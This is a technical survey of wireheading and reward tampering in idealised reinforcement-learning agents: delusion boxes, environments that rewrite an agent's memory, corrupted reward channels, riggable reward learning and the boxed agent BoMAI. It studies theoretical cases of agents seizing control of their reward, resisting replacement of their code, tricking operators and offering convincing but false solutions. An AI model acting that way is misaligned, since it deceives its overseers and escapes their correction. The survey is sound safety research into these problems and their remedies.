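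Catt and colleagues show that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. They did not establish this for a particular class, but reflective oracles provide one. Another assumption, the "sensibly off-policy" condition, is that an unusual action does not put the agent's predicted behaviour much further from the optimum than its usual actions do.

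A constructed example shows why optimising one action may not be enough. An agent receives 0.5 per step from ordinary actions. Its delusion box needs two activation commands in a row. The first gives no reward, and from the second onwards the reward is 1 at every step. Over 100 steps, sending both commands gives a total reward of 99, and sending neither gives 50. Suppose the agent's self-model gives only a 0.1% chance that it will send the second command. Sending the first then gives up 0.5 in immediate reward and raises later reward by an average of 0.001 · (99 − 49.5), or about 0.05. The agent therefore doesn't send it, and the self-model turns out to be correct. Planning two actions would solve this case, but a box that needed three commands would cause the same problem.

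Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of planned actions, there are a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent's behaviour does not converge to the best response to its beliefs, even when realizability holds. Their proof adapts Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The result disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that the off-policy condition holds for all reasonable classes, except perhaps a few exotic ones.

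Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Embedded universal predictive intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, combines them in hypotheses called universes. As in joint AIXI, a universe generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The framework can use a reflective oracle or the new reflective universal inductor, a mixture of universes whose programs can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a consistent mixture exists.

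| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question the oracle answers | Does machine M output 1 with probability above p? | Does the mixture give the next bit a probability above p? |
| Programs that stop producing output | The oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | The missing probability adds nothing to the predictions |
| Priors of different agents | May differ | Must be the same |
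| Planning | Unlimited horizon | Approximate, over a finite horizon that may grow |

With either device, the predictions converge to the truth in every universe of the class, including universes that contain such agents. Groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, provided that their planning horizons grow without limit and their approximation errors shrink to zero. This result holds without the off-policy condition.

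Those beliefs can still be dogmatic. Meulemans and colleagues warn that embedding may make this worse, because the agent can treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. The agent could then find even a harmless box command unattractive, because sending it would be evidence of such a universe.

The framework also relies on a shared oracle, and its agents are incomputable. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision algorithm.

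### Histories that the environment can rewrite

These repairs put the true environment among the hypotheses, but they still assume an accurate history. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, the environment outputs the agent's entire memory at each step. That memory may differ from what happened, but the agent plans as though it were accurate.

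When the environment can change the agent's recorded history, the agent can eliminate the true environment. In the first toy example, the agent took action 1 and observed 1, leaving A (always 1) and B (repeats the action). If the environment changes the recorded observation to 0, only C (always 0) is consistent, so the agent discards the true environment and becomes certain of a false one. If the environment later restores the entry, A and B become consistent again. The set Q_h can therefore gain members, which is impossible with a reliable history, and the true environment's posterior weight can fall below its prior weight.

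A single false entry in the history can also decide an agent's belief in a delusion box. In the example of 10-bit commands, one success raised the belief from 1% to about 90%, and one failure reduced it to zero. A forged record of either result would have the same effect. The delusion box, by contrast, changes an observation before the agent receives it, and the history correctly records both the command and the result.

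A deterministic agent can test its recorded history by recalculating what it would have done at each step. If a recorded action differs, the history is false. Orseau and Ring show how an environment can pass this test while repeatedly altering the history. For example, the environment lets the history grow by ten steps, deletes the last five and changes the last remaining observation. No recorded action follows that observation, so every action in the history is still one the agent would have taken.

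A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that it wouldn't protect every agent from forgeries of the correct length. Their environment shows the prediction-seeking agent only zeros until the agent's responses to a record of all zeros and to a record of all ones would both have become computable. The environment can then write a complete false history with the right actions, and it alternates between the two records at every step. The agent's beliefs alternate too, and it never considers that its memory is changing.

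The same method works against a reward-seeking agent in environments where it stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable. Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeking agent with a reliable clock can be deceived only finitely many times, because no environment can keep predicting its actions. They concede that this argument doesn't rule out an environment that turns the true history into a false one without predicting the agent.

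An environment that changes the agent's memory can also make randomness necessary. In another of their environments, the agent has the same memory at steps 2 and 3, and from step 3 onwards it receives a reward only if its action differs from the one at step 2. A deterministic agent repeats its action, receives nothing, and gets the same memory back, so it never earns a reward. With two actions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds half the time.

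An agent that knows its memory may be false needs a different rule for updating its beliefs. Orseau and Ring propose weighing each environment q by how readily it could have produced the current memory m at any time:

weight of q = w_q · (1/Γ) · sum over t of γₜ · (share of action sequences of length t after which q outputs m)

Here w_q is the prior weight, γₜ discounts later steps and Γ is the sum of the discounts. The agent doesn't assume it knows the time or its own past actions. It rules out an environment only if no sequence of actions could ever have led that environment to produce m.

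A fabricated past is hard for the agent to dismiss. Suppose m is a patternless record of L binary actions. An environment that faithfully records actions produces m after only one of the 2^L possible action sequences. An environment that outputs m whatever the agent does needs a program of about L bits to store it. Both environments' weights therefore include a factor of about 2^(−L), and the faithful environment's weight is discounted further because it produces m only at step L. Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign such probabilities.

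### Statement 6: the reward-seeking agent and survival

The environment may also be able to change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau combine this danger with the delusion box. They place the code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An external oracle runs whatever code is there, so the inner environment does not have to compute the agent's choices. Each action now has three parts: a program for the box, an action for the inner environment and a proposed next version of the agent's code.

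Statement 6 claims that the reward-seeking agent becomes equivalent to the survival agent, which has utility 1 while its original code is in place and 0 otherwise. The claim concerns versions of both agents that already know the true environment, and it has two special conditions:

- The only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton" that always takes the same inner action and makes the box output 0.
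- The box can change the reward while leaving the agent enough information to determine the true reward.

While its original code is in place, the reward-seeking agent can set every reward to 1. When the simpleton is in place, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, which makes the two utility functions the same. The horizons are also the same, so the agents have the same reasons to choose each action. (The survival agent's definition checks the code at the end of a step and the argument checks it at the start, but this can matter only at the edge of the horizon.)

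If the environment could install a different replacement program that also set every reward to 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by being replaced, while the survival agent would still resist. The equivalence holds because replacement ends the reward, not because the reward-seeking agent values its code. The condition on information lets the agent use the box while still observing threats in the inner environment.

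Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume, but do not prove, that the learning version behaves similarly and becomes identical in the limit. A learning agent may never discover the box, and the survival agent can stop exploring.

Agents that must overwrite their observations face a conflict between using the box and watching for danger. A goal-seeking agent might find a safe state before using the box, or it might pursue its goal in the inner environment. For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau assume a replacement that passes the inner observations through unchanged. If those observations are hard to predict, replacement causes many prediction errors, so the version that knows the environment also tries to survive. The learning version must risk prediction errors to find out what threatens it.

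### Statement 7: the knowledge-seeking agent

According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent, again for the version that knows its environment. It still has a reason to protect its code, since a replacement might not seek knowledge. But staying intact isn't enough to satisfy its utility function, and the delusion box can't supply unlimited knowledge.

The argument uses a simpler stand-in, an agent that has utility 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. Ring and Orseau assume that after a modification this agent receives only a predictable 0. Surprise then requires the original code, but the original code doesn't guarantee surprise. (Their paper prints the two implication arrows the other way round, though its explanation supports this reading.)

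The halving bound limits how often the stand-in can be surprised in a deterministic environment, however long it survives, whereas the survival agent can have utility 1 at every step.

Two agents with different utility functions may still act the same way, so the argument needs an environment in which they would choose differently. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe room where it predicts everything correctly, or enter a passage that surprises it 25 times in 50 steps and then replaces its code. Over a horizon of 100 steps, the survival agent prefers the room, and the surprise-seeking agent, which stands in for the knowledge-seeking agent, prefers the passage. For the knowledge-seeking agent itself, whose utility is −ρ(h) at a single future step, the choice would also depend on what its history contains after the replacement. Ring and Orseau's argument does not specify this.

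## When the same data fit the intended reward and the displayed one

A reward-seeking agent uses a delusion box because its utility depends only on the reward it observes. Its designers usually intend the reward to stand for something else, such as a tidy room or a won game of chess. An agent that cared about the room itself would gain nothing from a box that improved only the reward. But it would first have to learn that the reward stands for the room, and its history may fit other interpretations of the reward equally well.

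### The message and its referent

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They argue that it can never distinguish a message about the goal from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion. Such an agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

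In a constructed example, an agent tidies a room. An operator inspects the room and presses a key marked 1 or 0, and a computer stores the number in its memory and passes it to the agent as the reward. The agent considers three models of what makes the reward 1: a tidy room, a press of the 1 key, or a 1 in the memory. As long as the operator judges correctly and nobody interferes, the three models predict the same rewards, so observations leave their relative weights where the prior set them. The same is true of an environment with an unused delusion box and the same environment without the box.

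The agent can tell the models apart by intervening. First it presses the 1 key itself while the room is untidy. Then it writes a 1 to the memory while nobody presses a key. Both times it receives a reward of 1.

| What makes the reward 1 | Prior | After the agent presses the key | After the agent writes to the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy room | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A press of the 1 key | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
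| A 1 in the memory | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The history records the number that the computer passes on, so the memory model can't fail here. If the cable to the agent had changed that number, a model that placed the reward at the end of the cable would have fit the history instead. Each successful experiment shifts belief from models that place the reward in the room towards models that place it closer to the agent.

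The agent also has a reason to experiment. The key and memory models together start with 0.4 of the weight. The agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step from tidying and would lose one step's reward if the test failed. By the earlier formula for the value of a test, it should press the key if it plans at least two steps ahead. If the starting weight were much smaller, it would have to plan much further ahead.

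The argument therefore requires an agent that gives the displayed reward appreciable weight, a test that sacrifices little reward, and actions that can reach the key or the memory. A universal agent has the displayed models among its hypotheses, but its prior determines their weight, and a dogmatic prior can make the test look disastrous. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a blog summary of the 2022 paper, discusses two assumptions about the agent's abilities. The first concerns its range of actions. The summary acknowledges that this assumption fails for an AI with only restricted actions, though internet access could provide many complex ones. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one at any winnable game.

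Cohen and Hutter need these stronger assumptions to conclude, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The ambiguity in the data makes tampering attractive, but whether the agent succeeds depends on what it can do and on who tries to stop it. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen also discusses the earlier doubt about whether training with rewards produces a system that aims at reward.

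In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) expect AIXI to come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses, because this model is true. But being true doesn't raise a model's odds against a rival that predicts the same rewards. The operator's ordinary mistakes could distinguish the two models without any experiment. Suppose the agent can see the keys, and the tidy-room model allows for an operator who presses the wrong key 1% of the time. Each wrong press then multiplies the odds of the key model against the tidy-room model by 100, and each correct press raises them by about 1%. If the odds start at 1:1,000, two wrong presses are enough to raise them to 10:1.

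### Corrupted reward channels

In the example, the agent's uncertainty concerns which events the reward depends on. Designers face a related problem even if the agent knows exactly what state the world is in. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study it by adding a corruption function C to a Markov decision process, this time with a state that the agent can observe. In state s, the agent observes

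observed reward = C_s(true reward)

In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it always observes the maximum reward there. C then maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and may leave rewards unchanged elsewhere.

They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knows both the true rewards and the corruption. Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case in which every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. The worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy.

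The proof pairs each hypothesis with a mirror image. If the true reward in a state is x, its mirror image is 1 − x, and the mirrored corruption function turns 1 − x into the same observed reward. Suppose the robot observes 1 in the shower and 0.5 in the kitchen. One hypothesis is that the true rewards are 1 and 0, and its mirror image is that they are 0 and 1, with both sensors wrong. A robot that spends n of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen has a regret of 100 − n under the first hypothesis and n under the second. At least one of these is 50 or more, and the worst policy has a regret of 100.

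The two hypotheses predict the same observations for every policy, including those that explore everything, so no amount of experience can distinguish them. In the key example, an experiment could distinguish the models, but the result led the agent towards tampering.

Everitt and colleagues then restrict the possibilities by assuming that some states are known to be safe, that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt, and that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2. They also let the agent move between all states and stay in any of them. They show that even then, a Bayesian agent that tries to compensate for corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret. Having few corrupt states helps little if the agent searches for the state that looks best, because a corrupt state may look better than any other.

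An agent can learn again if it gets information about a state from a source other than that state's own reward sensor. Suppose the robot reads in the laboratory, which it knows to be safe, that the shower has a true reward of 0. It can then rule out the hypothesis that the shower is worth 1, whatever the shower's sensor shows. Everitt and colleagues call this approach decoupled reinforcement learning, and conclude that it can sometimes fully overcome corruption from systematic sensory errors. They consider learning values from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning the safest versions, because of how their feedback loops are structured. An agent that learns by watching a supervisor is more vulnerable, because it will overrate a state if it systematically misreads the supervisor's action there as a wish to stay.

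The other remedy, quantilisation, makes the agent optimise observed reward less strongly but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In its simplest form, the agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1,000 states pass and ten of them are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one with probability 1%, whereas a maximiser might go straight to one. This helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

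### Utility computed on a model

Hibbard proposes to take the displayed reward out of the utility function altogether. His agent infers a model of its environment from the history and then calculates utility from the states of that model:

(1) q₀ = the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q)

(2) u(h) = the sum over all z of P(z | h, q₀) · u₀(h, z)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h, z is a possible history of the internal states of q₀, and u₀ assigns a utility to each z. Because q₀ may involve chance, line (2) averages over the internal states that could have accompanied the same observations.

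The designers don't know q₀ in advance, so they write the utility function in terms of a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must then find the parts of its model that match "John Smith" and "healthy". Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing and that the approach cannot work in arbitrary environments. He expects it to work in the physical world, about which designers can make reasonable assumptions.

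One of his examples shows why such an agent would not use a delusion box. The environment has a hidden bit s that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent normally observes s, but can overwrite the observation. The agent's utility is 1 whenever its previous action matched s. If it keeps observing s, it can predict the bit correctly on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875. If it always overwrites the observation, it can only guess, and its average utility is 0.5.

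The agent avoids overwriting here because it needs observations to keep track of an unpredictable environment. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so overwriting them makes no difference to how well it does.

The definition gives no rule for choosing between equally probable programs. This is harmless when the box is unused, since the program without a box is normally shorter and both describe the same environment behind the sensor. The missing rule matters when the programs differ on what a command does. In a constructed example, the utility is 1 when a room is warm. At each step the agent can use a heater, which works 80% of the time, or send a command after which the thermometer always shows "warm". The command changes only the display under model D, but warms the room under model E. The two models are equally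 probable, and the agent hasn't yet checked what the thermometer shows after it stops sending the command.

If the agent selects E, it sends the command and calculates a utility of 1 at every step, even if the room is cold. The thermometer keeps showing "warm", as both models predict, so E never loses weight relative to D. An agent that averaged over the two models would value the command at 0.5 and the heater at 0.8, so it would use the heater. With a long enough horizon, it would also test the command, because it would gain from knowing whether the room really gets warm.

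Planning with a single model removes that reason to test. Hibbard's agent therefore begins with a training period in which a separate utility function directs it to learn its environment. The mature agent's safety depends on whether training included a comparison that distinguishes the intended reward from the displayed one. Without that comparison, the agent can end up pursuing the displayed reward, even with no incentive to deceive itself, because the wrong model was slightly shorter.

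Hibbard also proves that such an agent will not rewrite its utility function into one that favours self-delusion. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or change the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Orseau and Ring's environments violate the first assumption.

### Reward as evidence about utility

Hibbard's designers have to specify the utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter let the agent learn it from rewards instead. A person with a true utility function u* observes the state s and issues an inner reward ř = u*(s). The agent observes

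r = d_s(ř)

where d_s is the self-delusion function, which is part of the state. If the agent leaves its sensor alone, d_s changes nothing. If it makes the sensor always show 1, d_s turns every inner reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B gives the probability of each state after an action and of each observed reward in a state. C gives each possible utility function u a prior weight. After observing r in state s, the agent treats r as the true utility of s and rules out every u for which u(s) is not r.

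This alone doesn't help, because all the remaining utility functions assign the value r to the state, so the agent's expected utility is exactly the reward it observes. It therefore chooses the action that leads to the most favourable evidence. Suppose a chess-playing agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and considers two utility functions that both value the neutral position at 0. The true one has weight 2/3 and values a loss at −1, while the other has weight 1/3 and values a loss at 1. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, it rules out the true utility function and concludes that it has achieved the maximum.

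Everitt and Hutter block this with a condition on actions. For a state s, C(r | s) is the total weight of the utility functions that give s the value r. They assume that the two sets of beliefs agree in every state where the sensor is intact:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

They then allow only actions for which this equation holds in every state that might result. Fixing the sensor at 1 in a lost position fails the condition, because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 and C assigns it only 1/3. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or find the sensor in the agent's representation of the world.

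Under an allowed action, the agent's expected belief in each utility function after the reward equals its belief beforehand. The value of the action therefore reduces to

V(a) = the sum over all s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The formula no longer contains the observed reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent does not lose deliberately. It can still learn, because any particular reward may change its beliefs greatly, as long as the changes average to zero.

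Everitt and Hutter say that fixing the reward at 0 is also allowed in this example, but their definition allows it only in the neutral position. In the lost position, C assigns probability 0 to a reward of 0. The agent's choice is the same either way.

In a toy model with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always fixed its reward at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor. It recovered the weights C from B after its designers identified just two well-chosen states as free of delusion.

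The theorem covers one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter don't settle what happens over longer interactions. The theorem also allows a utility function that values the displayed reward itself. Such a function fits every observed reward, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor, so evidence can never eliminate it. Suppose the true utility function starts with a weight of 0.01, the displayed-reward function starts with 0.001, and experience eventually eliminates all the others. The displayed-reward function then ends up with 1/11 of the weight. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its weight might be too small to cause trouble, or that designers could admit only utility functions that don't depend on d_s. The second option requires designers to find the sensor in the agent's representation after all.

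### Learning that the learner can rig

The condition that expected beliefs stay the same also appears in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a learning process as a rule that gives each complete history h a probability distribution over reward functions R. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, and unriggable if it can't.

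A stronger property is that learning consists only of discovering facts about the environment. The process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that

P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then affect which facts it discovers, but not which reward function is correct in a given environment.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor's gives 1. The same rule can be harmless or riggable, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

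| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the second case, the parents may disagree, and if they do, the result depends on which one the child asks. No fixed P(R | μ) can describe this. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the probability of the banker reward function would have to be 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if the child asks the father.

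In the third case, the child can choose the easier reward function by asking the mother. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father, even though asking the father has a higher value under each reward function taken separately. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way, and that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

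Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets a reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as an uninfluenceable one defined over a large enough set of environments. An unriggable process can therefore meet the formal standard without learning what its designers intended.

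In a small grid-world test of the parent example, the agent could fetch money for a banker or a stethoscope for a doctor. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, it treated both reward functions as equally likely, so fetching the money had a nominal value of 4.9, although its value under the correct reward function was −0.1.

Their repair is to score the agent by the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had not switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what people would otherwise have written. In the grid world, the default policy was to ask the mother. An agent that already knew her answer went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

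Anyone who can change the sensor can rig a rule that the true reward is whatever the sensor shows. The designers could apply the same kind of repair to the delusion box by asking the agent to maximise the reward it would have observed if it had taken the same inner actions and always sent the identity program. In an environment with a box, this is by definition the inner environment's reward, which no box program can change. The agent would still need accurate beliefs about observations it never received, which on-policy learning doesn't guarantee. The inner reward may also depend on a key that the agent can reach through its inner actions.

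Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance to make one uninfluenceable.

### A prior for a sealed room

When no observation separates two models, the prior determines which has more weight. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) therefore design a prior that favours the model they want. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. "Boxed" refers to this room, not to a delusion box.

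BoMAI interacts in episodes of a fixed number of steps. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. If the operator opens the door to the room, the episode ends and any remaining steps have a reward of 0. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and all the episode's rewards are settled by then, so power outside the room is of no use to it.

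Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor and relies on the mentor less over time, but it hands the mentor control for whole episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor. The proof assumes prior support, their term for realizability of both the environment and the mentor's policy.

These results don't ensure that BoMAI believes the outside world is irrelevant. It could model its reward as the number the operator gives, or as the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models may fit the history equally well. If BoMAI believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory.

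The prior separates these models by how much memory they need during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine with two working tapes. During an episode, it can use only one of them, which has ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can also use the other, which is unlimited. A model in which the outside world is frozen during an episode can leave all calculations about that world until the episode is over. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to calculate those effects during the episode, using the ℓ-cell tape. The prior weight of a model includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell lowers the weight.

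The penalty has to be severe enough to outweigh other differences between the models. Suppose the memory model needs ten more cells than the operator model but has 2^15 times its weight before the penalty. With β = 1/2, the penalty reduces that advantage by a factor of 2^10, so the memory model is still 32 times as probable. With β = 1/10, the penalty reduces it by a factor of 10^10, and the operator model becomes about 305,000 times as probable. BoMAI plans with the most probable model, so it ignores the memory model in the second case.

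Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a model benign if its rewards match some real feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Their safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more cells than the true environment μ. The probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models then approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

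The space requirement is a strong assumption. It implies that μ is itself benign, since μ is perfectly accurate and can't use more cells than itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI. The theorem therefore shows how a prior can favour a true belief about a room that is already secure. It also doesn't establish how small β must be in practice, or how many episodes will pass before BoMAI stops using dangerous models.

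As evidence for the space requirement, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter report that among agents with above-median scores on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of learning programs, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory. The result doesn't test the claim about every accurate model in BoMAI's class, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

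Even with a benign model, BoMAI maximises the reward the operator gives, so it has an incentive to offer convincing solutions whether or not they are correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't regard this failure as dangerous, because people can keep adjusting the procedure until it works. They suggest that after a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team of operators could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument that a new proposal will fail. The operators could then use what they learn to judge later proposals.
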